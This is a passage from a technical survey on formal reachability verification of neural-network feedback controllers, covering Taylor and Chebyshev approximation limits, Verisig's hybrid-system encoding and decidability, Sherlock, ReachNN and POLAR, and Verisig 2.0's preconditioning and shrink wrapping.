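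The gate is smooth for all real x, but its denominator 1 + e^(−x/τ) is zero at the complex numbers x = ±iπτ. At these points, called poles, the function becomes infinite. A Taylor series around a real centre m converges only within a circle that reaches to the nearest pole, at distance √(m² + π²τ²). Let w be the largest half-width for which a Taylor polynomial of degree N keeps the error below a tolerance tol. For large N,

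w ≈ √(m² + π²τ²) · tol^(1/N).

As N increases, the second factor approaches 1, so w approaches the distance to the pole but never exceeds it. The limit is tightest at m = 0, where the controller switches modes. On a wider set, raising the degree increases the error.

A Chebyshev polynomial instead matches the function at points spread over the whole interval. If the poles lie at a distance d directly above and below the centre, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to ρ^(−N), where

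ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

This number exceeds 1 for every w, so a high enough degree can handle any width. The required degree grows roughly in proportion to w/d. The following errors are for the sigmoid on [−4, 4], where the poles are at distance π and ρ is about 2.06:

| Degree | Taylor error | Chebyshev error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 5.8·10⁻¹¹ |

Since the sigmoid's values all lie between 0 and 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 8 is useless on this interval.

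With τ = 1, m = 0 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the measured Taylor half-width at degree 32 was about 2.1, within 2% of the formula's prediction. The Chebyshev half-width passed π near degree 20 and reached 5.1 at degree 32. At degree 4, which the closed-loop experiments used, the measured Taylor half-width was 2.2 times the predicted one, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

Xie and Alanwar then ran the same polynomial zonotope analysis once with Taylor polynomials and once with Chebyshev polynomials. Two of the systems were oscillators, one whose damping contains the term 1/(1 + x²) and one whose damping is controlled by a sigmoid gate. Both state variables had to stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and end within ±0.5. For suitably large initial sets, the Taylor enclosures exploded at steps 17 and 21, so the verdict was "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved both specifications.

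The Chebyshev version's advantage over the Taylor version is much smaller in closed loop than in approximation error. The largest initial sets it could handle were 1.09 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor version's for the two oscillators, and 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide for TORA with sigmoid and tanh controllers. The analysis encloses its error terms in a new box at every step, and the resulting wrapping limits both versions. Xie and Alanwar had predicted that sharper gates would widen the gap, but the limit from wrapping tightened almost as fast as the poles moved closer. Splitting the initial set also helps. In one test on the first oscillator, the Taylor version had to split the set in two to prove what the Chebyshev version proved without splitting.

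Both versions proved the specifications of four published benchmarks with their original initial sets, including TORA and cruise control, and their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits. The choice of polynomial therefore matters mainly for initial sets much wider than those in current benchmarks. It makes no difference for polynomial dynamics, which need no approximation, and changing the polynomial brought no gain for a ReLU controller in closed loop. The limit also does not apply to the regression that CORA's developers prefer for sigmoid networks, since regression fits the whole interval too. The experiments did not include regression, so they do not show whether Chebyshev polynomials would improve CORA's network analysis.

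All these proofs concern discrete-time maps. For a continuous plant, Xie and Alanwar approximate the motion over each time step with one fourth-order Runge–Kutta step. Extending the proofs to the continuous plant would require bounds on the integration error and on the states between steps. CORA's flowpipes already include both.

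## Sigmoid and tanh networks rewritten as hybrid systems

The zonotope methods replace each sigmoid or tanh neuron with a simpler function and add a bound on the error. Verisig, a tool from the University of Pennsylvania, instead rewrites the network exactly as differential equations, so a solver built for plants can analyse the controller and the plant together. The paper *Verisig* introduced the method with Flow* as the solver.

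### The sigmoid as a motion in time

The sigmoid satisfies σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), so its slope depends only on its own value. To turn this into a motion, fix the neuron's input x and let g(t, x) = σ(tx). By the chain rule,

dg/dt = x·g(1 − g), with g = 0.5 at t = 0.

At t = 1, g equals σ(x), so a solver obtains the neuron's output by integrating this equation from t = 0 to t = 1. This artificial time is separate from the plant's time. For x = 2, g starts at 0.5 with slope 2·0.5·0.5 = 0.5, passes σ(1) ≈ 0.731 at t = 0.5, and reaches σ(2) ≈ 0.881 at t = 1.

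The derivative of tanh is tanh′(x) = 1 − tanh²(x), so the function g(t, x) = tanh(tx) satisfies dg/dt = x(1 − g²). It starts at g = 0 when t = 0, and for x = 2 it reaches 0.964 at t = 1. The right-hand sides for sigmoid and tanh are both polynomials, which suits a Taylor model solver because the Picard operator then only multiplies and integrates polynomials. ReLU has a kink and satisfies no smooth equation of this kind, so Verisig handles only sigmoid and tanh networks.

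### One mode per layer

A hybrid system follows differential equations within a mode and can jump to another mode when a condition, the guard, holds. A jump may reset variables to new values. Each mode has an invariant, a condition that must stay true while the system is in that mode.

Take a network with L layers, counting the linear output layer, and N neurons in each hidden layer. Verisig's encoding has L + 1 modes, q₀ to q_L, and 2N states, plus a clock t and a variable u for the output. Each neuron j of the current layer has two states. P_j is the moving value g, and J_j is the neuron's weighted input, which stays constant within a mode. The system runs as follows:

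1. In q₀, the P variables hold the network's inputs. The invariant t ≤ 0 and the guard t = 0 make the system leave this mode at once.
2. The jump into a hidden layer's mode sets J = WP + b, using that layer's weights W and biases b. It then sets every P_j to 0.5 and t to 0.
3. Within the mode, P_j′ = J_j P_j(1 − P_j), J_j′ = 0 and t′ = 1. The invariant t ≤ 1 and the guard t = 1 force a jump after exactly one unit of time.
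4. The jump into q_L sets u = WP + b, using the output layer's weights and biases.

Each hidden layer's mode ends with the exact outputs of that layer, so the values of u in q_L equal the network's outputs. For a tanh layer, P_j starts from 0 and follows the tanh equation. Every layer reuses the same 2N states, so a deeper network needs more modes but no more states.

The published definition has a small gap because it doesn't reset t on the last jump, although the invariant of q_L requires t ≤ 0. If the definition were followed literally, no run could enter q_L, so the computed set of outputs would be empty.

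### A network with two neurons

The developers illustrate the encoding with two inputs, y₁ in [2, 3] and y₂ in [1, 2], and one hidden layer:

h₁ = σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1),
h₂ = σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2),
u = 3h₁ + 5h₂.

The hybrid system has three modes. In q₀, P₁ and P₂ hold y₁ and y₂. The jump to q₁ sets J₁ = 0.3P₁ + 0.2P₂ + 0.1, which lies in [0.9, 1.4], and J₂ = 0.1P₁ + 0.5P₂ + 0.2, which lies in [0.9, 1.5]. It then resets P₁ and P₂ to 0.5. After one unit of time, P₁ lies in [0.711, 0.802] and P₂ lies in [0.711, 0.818]. The last jump sets u = 3P₁ + 5P₂.

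All the weights are positive and the sigmoid is increasing, so u is smallest at the inputs (2, 1) and largest at (3, 2). Its exact range is [8σ(0.9), 3σ(1.4) + 5σ(1.5)], or about [5.69, 6.49]. Computing separate ranges for P₁ and P₂ gives the same result because both neurons reach their extremes at the same inputs. With weights of mixed signs, the analysis would have to track how the two neurons depend on the shared inputs.

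### Joining the network to the plant

The plant may itself be a hybrid system with several modes, such as a car that stops when it hits a wall. Verisig adds the network's modes to the plant's, with a separate clock for each. During a control period, the plant moves and u stays constant. At the next reading, the system jumps into q₀ and runs through the network's modes. *Verisig* specifies that the plant's state and clock pause during this step. The system then returns to the plant's modes with the new u.

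This composition assumes that the network computes its output instantly. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) note in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that modeling the computing time would also require a component that holds the network's output.

Flow* represents the variables of both the plant and the network as Taylor models, so after the network's last mode, u is a polynomial in the same variables as the plant's state, plus a remainder. This preserves the dependency between state and input through the network, which JuliaReach loses when it converts to zonotopes.

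### What an algorithm can decide about the network

An exact encoding does not by itself provide an algorithm that always gives an answer. Verisig's developers first ask, for the network alone, whether all inputs that satisfy one condition produce outputs that satisfy another. Both conditions are statements of real arithmetic, built from polynomial equations and inequalities. Alfred Tarski's procedure decides every such statement, but it doesn't cover the exponential function, which sigmoids add.

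For one hidden layer, a substitution removes the exponentials. In the example above, let z₁ = e^(−y₁/10) and z₂ = e^(−y₂/10). Then

h₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)·z₁³z₂²),
h₂ = 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)·z₁z₂⁵),

and both equations become polynomial after multiplication by the denominators. In general the weights must be rational, so that a common denominator d turns all the exponents into whole numbers. The theorem also requires e^b to be rational for every hidden bias b, and e^(α/d) to be rational for every end α of an input interval. Tarski's procedure can then decide the question. The substitution fails for a second hidden layer, whose neurons take exponentials of the first layer's outputs.

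Ordinary decimal biases and interval ends, including those in the example, violate these rationality conditions because e^q is irrational for every nonzero rational q. Ivanov and colleagues suggest widening the input intervals slightly, which is sound and lets their ends meet the conditions. The biases need a separate fix, such as treating each one as an extra input that ranges over a tiny interval.

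For deeper networks, the developers prove decidability only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture, which *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) still treats as open. Under the conjecture, if n complex numbers z₁, …, z_n are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, z_n, e^(z₁), …, e^(z_n) are algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients except the trivial one. According to *Algorithmic applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, Macintyre and Wilkie showed in the 1990s that the conjecture implies that real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable. Without the conjecture, the decidability of this arithmetic is also an open question. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) attributes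 to Tarski the conjecture that it is decidable.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove a converse. An algorithm that could verify every network built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common function ln(ReLU(x) + 1) would also decide real arithmetic with exponentials. Their construction uses the identity

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x for 0 < x < 1,

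which lets such networks express logarithms. Since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, logarithms give products, and from these the proof builds the other operations. For these networks, a general verification algorithm is thus exactly as hard to find as an answer to Tarski's question. The proof depends on the fourth activation function, so it doesn't settle the matter for networks that use only sigmoid and tanh.

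Safety verification of Verisig's hybrid system is decidable if a small error is allowed. The sigmoid can be computed to any desired precision, so the system belongs to the class for which the procedure of Gao and colleagues always returns "safe" or "δ-unsafe". The tool dReach is based on this procedure, but in tests by Verisig's developers it could not handle more than a few dozen variables. They therefore used Flow*, which offers no decidability guarantee but can analyse networks with a few hundred neurons per layer.

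### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning problem, a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to drive up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. At each step its position p changes by the current speed v, and v changes by 0.0015u − 0.0025cos(3p), where the control input u lies between −1 and 1. The controller has two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. The car earns a reward of 100 at the top and loses 0.1u² at each step. Researchers usually consider the problem solved if the average reward over 100 random runs is at least 90. Verisig's developers set out to prove a reward of at least 90 whenever the car starts at rest from a position between −0.6 and −0.4.

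The controller acts very differently from different starting positions, which causes large errors when the initial set is wide. The developers therefore divided the range by hand into 13 intervals, each between 0.005 and 0.03 wide. Verisig proved the property for 12 of them, taking 465 to 1,424 s each and about three hours in total. The car needs at most 100 steps from ten of these intervals, and at most 109 and 112 from the other two. Runs near the ends of the range took longer because the car may reach the left boundary from there, and the analysis then has to follow several branches.

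The proof failed for [−0.6, −0.59]. A simulation from −0.6 then gave a reward of only 88, so the failure reflected a real weakness in the controller. The developers suspect that few training runs started in this interval, and suggest retraining the controller with more runs that do.

### The quadrotor

In the second experiment, a network steers a quadrotor along a planned path between obstacles. The network approximates a model predictive controller, which chooses control inputs by optimising over predicted future motion. The quadrotor model has six state variables, which describe position and velocity relative to the plan. The network has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and selects one of eight actions, the combinations of two values each for pitch, roll and thrust.

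The quadrotor must stay within 0.32 m of the plan in each coordinate for 30 control steps. Its initial horizontal offset lies in [−0.05, 0.05] m in each direction. The developers divided this set of offsets into 16 squares, and Verisig proved the property for all of them. Verification took 647 to 3,534 s per square, about seven and a half hours in total.

The developers found this problem harder than Mountain Car because of its discrete actions, not its larger number of state variables. If a computed set contains states that lead to different actions, the analysis must follow each action separately, so the number of possible action sequences can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

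### Scaling with depth and width

The developers also timed the analysis of the network alone. They trained Mountain Car controllers with two to ten layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer, and computed each controller's range of outputs for one small input set. For comparison, they bounded each sigmoid by about 100 linear pieces and solved the resulting mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

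Mixed-integer programming was faster on small networks and on large ones with few layers, but its time grew exponentially with depth. Verisig's time grew linearly because it repeats the same kind of computation for each layer. The mixed-integer solver's times were also less predictable. With 64 neurons per layer, it finished a nine-layer network much faster than an eight-layer one, probably because it could exploit some peculiarity of the nine-layer problem.

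Widening a network increases Verisig's computation more than deepening it does, because each additional neuron per layer adds two states to the hybrid system. In tests with two layers and 100 to 1,000 neurons per layer, Ivanov and colleagues found that the running times of all the methods grew faster than linearly.

### Why an exact encoding gives inexact sets

The hybrid system has exactly the same outputs as the network, but Flow* only encloses its motion. The plant of the halving loop with the controller u = −tanh(x) shows where the error enters. The encoding sets J = x and follows P′ = x(1 − P²) from P = 0. If the solver keeps powers of x up to the third, then at t = 1 it obtains

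tanh(x) ∈ x − x³/3 + I.

For x = 1 the polynomial gives 0.667, while tanh(1) is 0.762. The remainder I must therefore include at least [−0.095, 0.095] for x in [−1, 1]. With this smallest possible remainder, the plant step gives

x + 0.5u ∈ 0.5x + x³/6 + [−0.048, 0.048],

whose range is [−0.71, 0.71]. The true next set is [−0.62, 0.62]. Separate ranges for x and u would give [−1.38, 1.38], so the encoding avoids most of the error from lost dependency. It still does worse than an ordinary zonotope that uses the slope between the ends of the tanh curve, which gives [−0.66, 0.66].

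Shorter time steps don't reduce this error, because it comes from dropping higher powers of x rather than of t. Keeping more powers of x reduces the error on [−1, 1], but the Taylor series of tanh around 0 converges only for |x| below π/2 (about 1.57). Xie and Alanwar describe the same limit for polynomial zonotopes. On a wider set, the tool has to split the initial states. The 2018 experiments showed no large approximation errors, but they used narrow initial sets.

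The method is slow because the solver has to integrate every neuron's equation. In Mountain Car, the car follows a discrete-time update, so every differential equation in the analysis comes from the network. The network's two hidden layers and tanh output require three integrations per control step, or about 300 over 100 steps. For a racing car controller with 64 neurons per layer, the encoding adds 128 states to a plant with four. Kochdumper and colleagues cite this growth in dimension as the main difficulty with the method.

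The analysis does all of this work to find g at t = 1, then discards the intermediate values. A specialised solver could avoid much of the work. For example, a sigmoid neuron's output increases with its input, so the two ends of the input range determine the exact output range. Flow*, which is general-purpose, doesn't use this property. The 2018 paper already suggested a specialised solver, and its published version also suggested a representation that would need less computation and avoid the integration.

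### What later tools kept

In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues took the second route and replaced each neuron's differential equation with a Taylor model, which is a Taylor polynomial of the activation function with a bound on its error. The network is still a hybrid system with one mode per layer, but its state changes only at the jumps between modes, where the Taylor models are applied. They compared the two versions on the same initial sets, which they again divided by hand.

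| Problem | Integrating each neuron | Taylor polynomial for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, most intervals | over 10 min | about 30 s |
| Cruise control, each of 20 intervals | over 9 h | about 25 min |
| Racing car, slowest of 40 intervals | over a day | under 1 h |

The speedup was smaller for the quadrotor because plant analysis takes up a larger share of its total time. In separate tests on the Mountain Car and cruise control networks, the new version also produced much smaller remainders. Integration therefore added time without improving precision. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR also avoid it.

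These tools still carried one symbolic description of the state through both the network and the plant. Ivanov and colleagues tested this approach on the cruise control problem. The controller has three layers of 20 tanh neurons, and several of its inputs depend on the same state variables. The mixed-integer method needs a separate range for each input, which discards these relations. Its error was about ten times that of the Taylor polynomial version, and the developers stopped some of its runs after 24 hours.

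Verisig's developers also compared the new version with NNV, which passes sets between its star-based network analysis and CORA. At the end of the 5 s scenario, NNV's sets were two to three times as large as Verisig's, but Verisig took 50% to 100% longer. They attribute the difference in size to NNV's conversions between sets. The comparison covers only one problem, and NNV could not use its exact analysis because the controller had tanh activations.

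## Fitting one polynomial to the whole controller

Verisig keeps the control input tied to the state by following the state through every layer of the network. Two other tools from 2019, Sherlock and ReachNN, preserve the same link without following the layers. At each reading they treat the controller as a single function N of the state, fit a polynomial p to it over the current set, and compute a bound ε on the difference. Every state x in the set then satisfies

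N(x) ∈ p(x) + [−ε, ε],

which is a Taylor model of the controller. Flow* stores the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus a remainder. Substituting this into p gives the control input in the same form, and Flow* then computes the plant's motion for one control period. The polynomial has to fit only over the current set, and the tool fits a new one at the next reading.

### Sherlock's regression

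Sherlock at first computed only a network's output range. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, extended it to closed loops with the following procedure:

1. Sample states from the current set and run the network on each.
2. Fit a polynomial to the results by least squares, with a penalty on large coefficients. Start with a linear fit, then fit quadratic terms to what is left over, and so on until the leftover is small enough.
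3. Replace the polynomial with flat pieces that stay within a chosen tolerance of it.
4. Use an optimiser to find the largest and smallest difference between the network and the flat pieces, and add the tolerance.

The samples affect only the choice of polynomial. The guarantee comes from steps 3 and 4, which cover every state in the set, so a poor sample makes ε larger, but ε is still a valid error bound.

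Step 3 is necessary because the optimiser solves mixed-integer linear programs, which can describe a ReLU network exactly, using yes-or-no variables for the neurons, but can't contain a polynomial. To build the flat pieces, Sherlock takes the tangent at some point and grows a box around that point for as long as it can prove that the tangent stays within the tolerance. It then repeats this on what is left uncovered. For x² on [0, 1] and a tolerance of 0.01, the tangent at c is off by (x − c)², so each piece can be 0.2 wide and five cover the interval.

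The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. For x² + y² on the unit square, the same tolerance takes an 8 × 8 grid of boxes. Sherlock therefore splits the polynomial into parts with few variables each and covers them separately. If x² and y² each get half the tolerance, eight intervals are enough for each, which makes 16 pieces instead of 64.

For TORA, the cart with a rotating weight, the fit over an initial box with sides of 0.1 is

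p = 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄ + quadratic terms,

with ε = 0.018 and every quadratic coefficient below 0.001. The linear part varies by 0.43 over the box. An analysis that kept only the output range would have to allow all of these inputs at every state, whereas the Taylor model leaves an uncertainty of 0.036. From an even smaller initial box, with sides of 0.01, the range version failed after two control periods. The polynomial version completed all 20.

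Dutta and colleagues tested ten systems with two to four state variables and controllers of 56 to 500 neurons, over 20 to 100 control periods. The range version failed on all of them. The polynomial version took 6.5 to 57 s on nine of them and 1,081 s on the unicycle, where Flow* accounted for 98% of the runtime. They also computed a flowpipe for a quadrotor model with 17 state variables, but the initial box was at most 0.01 wide. They report that the method is weak on large initial sets, which are hard to fit, and on trajectories that spread apart before they converge.

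In the halving loop, a linear fit recovers u = −x with ε = 0, so every computed set is exact. Zonotope methods bound the two neurons' bends separately, but here the bends cancel before the fit.

### Bernstein polynomials

ReachNN accepts any network with a known Lipschitz constant, a number L such that two inputs at distance r give outputs at most L·r apart. This includes controllers that mix ReLU and tanh neurons, which neither Sherlock nor Verisig could analyse. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, approximate the controller with Bernstein polynomials. For a function f on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

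B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)^(d−k), summed over k = 0, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The factor after f(k/d) is the probability of k heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. B(x) is therefore a weighted average of f at d + 1 evenly spaced points, with most of the weight on points near x.

With n inputs and degrees d₁, …, d_n, the sum runs over a grid:

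B(x) = Σ f(k₁/d₁, …, k_n/d_n) · P₁ · … · P_n.

Each input j has its own coin, which lands heads with probability x_j. P_j is the probability that this coin gives k_j heads in d_j tosses.

ReachNN encloses the current set in a box, rescales the box to [0, 1]ⁿ, and runs the network at the grid points. The network's outputs directly determine the polynomial, so ReachNN needs no regression.

The coin also explains the error bound. The share of heads, k/d, has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√d), so averaging changes the value of f by at most L/(2√d). For n inputs and a box whose longest side is w, the bound becomes

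ε = (L·w/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/d_n).

This formula requires no further evaluations, but it is very loose. With L = 10, w = 0.1 and two inputs, it gives an error bound of 0.41 for degree 3 in each input, and lowering the bound to 0.01 would require degree 5,000 in each.

### A sound bound from samples

In practice ReachNN divides the box into small cells and measures the difference between p and N at the centre of each cell. Samples alone would prove nothing about the states between them, but the Lipschitz constant limits how much the difference can change within a cell. The bound is

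ε = max |p(c) − N(c)| + L · √((w₁/m₁)² + … + (w_n/m_n)²),

where c runs over the cell centres, w_j is the length of side j, and m_j is the number of cells along it. The square root is the diagonal of a cell. No point is further than half a diagonal from the centre, and the formula allows for a change of L times that distance in both N and p. As the grid gets finer, ε approaches the true error.

The guarantee depends on L being a true upper bound, so ReachNN computes L from the weights. For each layer, it takes the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, and divides this by four if the layer is sigmoid, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. The product of these factors over all layers is a valid L. Interval bounds on each neuron's input can give a smaller L, because the sigmoid and tanh functions are flatter away from zero.

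The published proof has a gap because it assumes that p has the same Lipschitz constant as N, which holds for one input but can fail for more. For example, the function √(x² + y²) has L = 1 on the unit square, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable, x + y − 0.59xy, has slope √2 at the origin. Each partial derivative of p is a weighted average of slopes between neighbouring grid points, so none exceeds L, and the Lipschitz constant of p is at most √n·L for n inputs. Multiplying the second term of the bound by (1 + √n)/2 therefore makes the bound valid. This factor is 1.21 for two inputs and 1.5 for four.

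In the halving loop, both weight matrices stretch vectors by up to √2, so ReachNN would use L = 2, although the true constant is 1. The degree-1 Bernstein polynomial is the line through the end points, −x, which matches the controller exactly. The formula without samples still gives ε = 2 and the next set [−1.5, 1.5], no better than separate ranges for x and u. With 100 samples, the measured difference is 0 and the second term is 2·2/100 = 0.04, so ε = 0.04. The next state is then 0.5x ± 0.02, which lies in [−0.52, 0.52]. After ten steps, the enclosure is about ±0.0014, compared with the true ±0.001.

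### Why the method stops at a few inputs

A polynomial of degree d in each of n inputs requires (d + 1)ⁿ network evaluations, and the error bound requires many more. To keep the bound's second term below δ, ReachNN must divide side j into about L·w_j·√n/δ cells. The table uses L = 10, sides of length 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| Evaluations per control period | 2 inputs | 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Building the polynomial, degree 3 | 16 | 4,096 |
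| Bounding its error | 20,164 | about 2·10¹⁴ |

Sherlock avoids this grid. A quadratic in six variables has only 28 coefficients, so a modest number of samples can determine it, and the optimiser accounts for the states between them. The difficulty is the optimisation, whose running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Huang and colleagues compared ReachNN with Sherlock and Verisig on six systems of two to four state variables, each with four controllers. ReachNN verified 16 of the 24 cases. ReachNN and Sherlock both verified all six ReLU cases, but ReachNN took 7 to 460 times as long. In the case with the largest gap, it took 5,487 s and Sherlock took 12 s. ReachNN and Verisig each verified six of the 12 sigmoid and tanh cases, though not the same six. ReachNN also verified four of the six controllers with mixed activations. On one of these, an analysis with interval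 ranges broke down after 25 of the 35 control periods the proof required.

### Faster sampling and retrained controllers

The evaluations are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2020) did this in their tool ReachNN* and reported speedups of 7 to 422 times. The runtime for one ReLU case fell from 3,184 to 26 s.

The two largest speedups, 422× and 334×, are doubtful. They come from sigmoid and tanh controllers for TORA, where both versions stopped after seven of ten control periods with the verdict "No". Verisig had already proved that both controllers reach the goal. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) later reports that ReachNN* proved this too, in 13,350 and 2,416 s on a machine with more memory. The other speedups listed in the tool paper are at most about 120×.

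ReachNN* can also change the controller. It trains a new network to imitate the original one while lowering its Lipschitz constant, which reduces the error bound and the number of samples. *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* describes the training rule. If a small change to the weights can both improve imitation and lower the Lipschitz constant, the rule steps in the direction halfway between the two gradients. If the two goals conflict, it follows the imitation gradient after removing the part that would raise the Lipschitz constant.

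To show why this constant matters, they trained three networks per tool to imitate the same controller for a system with two state variables.

| Tool | Lipschitz constant | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | 9.34 | proved | 1,063 s |
| ReachNN | 100 | unknown | 6,668 s |
| ReachNN | 390 | unknown, stopped after 5 periods | 13 h |
| Verisig | 11.3 | unknown, stopped after 22 periods | 11.5 s |
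| Verisig | 400 | unknown, stopped after 5 periods | 3 s |
| Sherlock | 8.3, 50 and 93.6 | all proved | 6 s each |

Sherlock's error bound does not use the constant, which explains its steady running times. However, none of the networks it was tested on had a constant near 400, so the comparison does not show how it would perform on such a network.

In one test of ReachNN*, a controller had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The tool returned "unknown" for the original network after 12,718 s but verified a retrained one in 103 s. Retraining took another 245 s on average across the benchmarks. The proof covers only the new network, so the engineer must install it in place of the old one. In this test the retraining allowed a regression error of 0.4, so the two controllers could behave quite differently.

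*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems* also changes the network, but to avoid polynomials, which it criticises as slow and imprecise. It adds a layer that replaces each number in the state with an interval, so the network gives the same output for all states within the same intervals.

### The move to layer-by-layer methods

Wang and colleagues say that direct fitting captures the dependency between input and output better than ranges do, but that sampling limits it to a few dimensions. That limit applies more to ReachNN than to Sherlock, which handled the 17-variable quadrotor from a tiny initial set. Sherlock also relied on ReLU, which was a separate limitation.

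Layer-by-layer methods approximate each neuron's activation function, which has only one input, so a Bernstein polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 evaluations per neuron regardless of the number of state variables. Taylor model arithmetic combines these polynomials, so the control input remains a function of the state. However, errors from different neurons may add up where a fit to the whole network would let them cancel.

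When Huang and colleagues compared their layer-by-layer tool POLAR with Sherlock and ReachNN*, POLAR was the fastest on all six ReLU cases.

| Tool | Time on the six ReLU cases |
|---|---|
| POLAR | 1–19 s |
| Sherlock | 3–143 s |
| ReachNN*, with a graphics processor | 5–1,130 s |

The difference was greater on larger systems. For cruise control with a tanh controller, POLAR finished all 50 control periods, while ReachNN* computed only three. ReachNN* accepts only one control input, so it could not analyze the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables and three control inputs. POLAR verified the quadrotor in 1,271 s.

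Bernstein polynomials remained in use for approximating single neurons, in POLAR and in the network verifier that Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues describe in *BERN-NN* (2022). Some newer networks use Bernstein polynomials as their activation functions, which then need no approximation. According to *BernBRS* (2026), tools can compute tight output bounds for such networks in a few seconds, even for those with millions of parameters.

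## Carrying Taylor models through the network layer by layer

When a tool approximates the network neuron by neuron, each neuron's error passes through all later layers and then through the plant. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR both enclose each neuron in a Taylor model and differ mainly in how they keep these errors small.

### One layer at a time

At the start of a control period, the tool has an enclosure p(x₀) + I of the current state, where x₀ is the initial state. For a layer with weights W, biases b and activation function σ, it proceeds as follows:

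1. Compute the Taylor model of the neurons' inputs, z = Wp(x₀) + b, with remainder WI.
2. Bound the range [l, r] of each neuron's input.
3. For each neuron, choose a polynomial q that approximates σ on [l, r], and an interval E that contains the difference σ − q there.
4. Substitute the Taylor model of z into q and add E. Move terms above the chosen degree into the remainder.

After the last layer, the control input is a polynomial in x₀ plus a remainder. The plant solver takes the state and the input in the same variables and returns the next state in that form. Huang and colleagues prove by induction over the control periods that this preserves the dependence on the initial state.

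This link also helps when a module before or after the network applies different rules in different regions. Suppose the state is 0.5x₀ with x₀ in [−1, 1], and a rule applies only to states of at least 0.2. The tool can then restrict x₀ to [0.4, 1] and keep the same polynomial. Wang and colleagues use this technique, called domain contraction, in POLAR-Express, the 2023 successor to POLAR.

The remainder is the weak point. Let a neuron's input be z = p + e, where e is the unknown error in the remainder interval. A second-order expansion of σ around a point a gives

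σ(a) + σ′(a)(p − a) + σ″(a)(p − a)²/2
+ [σ′(a) + σ″(a)(p − a)]·e + σ″(a)e²/2 + E.

The first line is the new polynomial, and everything in the second line goes into the new remainder. The factor in square brackets depends on the range of p, so a wide set can amplify the errors from earlier layers as well as make E larger.

### Taylor expansions in Verisig 2.0

Verisig 2.0 handles sigmoid and tanh controllers. Like the 2020 version of Verisig, it expands each activation function around the midpoint of the neuron's input range and bounds the error with Taylor's theorem. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a sigmoid neuron whose input lies within 0.0914 of 0.1854. The second-order polynomial is

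0.546 + 0.248(z − 0.1854) − 0.0115(z − 0.1854)².

The third derivative of the sigmoid is at most 0.124 in absolute value on this range, so the error is at most 0.124·0.0914³/6, or about 0.000016. Doubling the width of the range would make the error roughly eight times as large.

Errors this small can still accumulate over several layers and many periods. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) adapts two techniques from plant analysis, preconditioning and shrink wrapping, to limit this growth.

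Verisig 2.0 preconditions the Taylor models before each layer's activation functions. It scales x₀ to [−1, 1] in every coordinate and writes the neurons' inputs as c + Mx₀ + N(x₀) + I, where M contains the linear coefficients and N the higher-order terms. It then factors M into QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R is triangular:

z = c + Qy, with y = Rx₀ + QᵀN(x₀) + QᵀI.

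The tool applies the activation functions to c + Qy, whose axes follow the set's main directions, and then substitutes the expression for y. If it instead left the layers as a chain of separate Taylor models, most of the variation would remain in the innermost model, and the rotation would have little effect after the first layer.

### Shrink wrapping

Remainders grow even when the network analysis is perfect, as the halving loop shows. Suppose that the state is 0.5x₀ + e, with e in [−0.1, 0.1]. The exact control input is −0.5x₀ − e, but Taylor model arithmetic stores the second part as the interval [−0.1, 0.1], unconnected to the e in the state. The plant step x + 0.5u then gives

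0.25x₀ + [−0.1, 0.1] + 0.5·[−0.1, 0.1] = 0.25x₀ + [−0.15, 0.15].

The true deviation shrinks to ±0.05, while the computed remainder grows to ±0.15. In each period, the polynomial part halves and the remainder grows by half. Keeping the input as a polynomial of the initial state preserves the dependency only for the part of the state the polynomial describes.

Shrink wrapping replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder. In the example, 0.5x₀ + e lies in [−0.6, 0.6], so the tool writes the state as 0.6y with a new variable y in [−1, 1]. The control input is now −0.6y, and the next state is exactly 0.3y. Without shrink wrapping, the enclosure of the next state would be [−0.4, 0.4].

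For shrink wrapping, Verisig 2.0 avoids the usual matrix inversion by enclosing the set in a box and introducing one new variable per coordinate. This caused no loss of precision in the developers' first experiments, but the box discards all relations among the state variables, and the new variables no longer link each initial state to the states it leads to. The tool therefore uses shrink wrapping only when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the Taylor model's total range.

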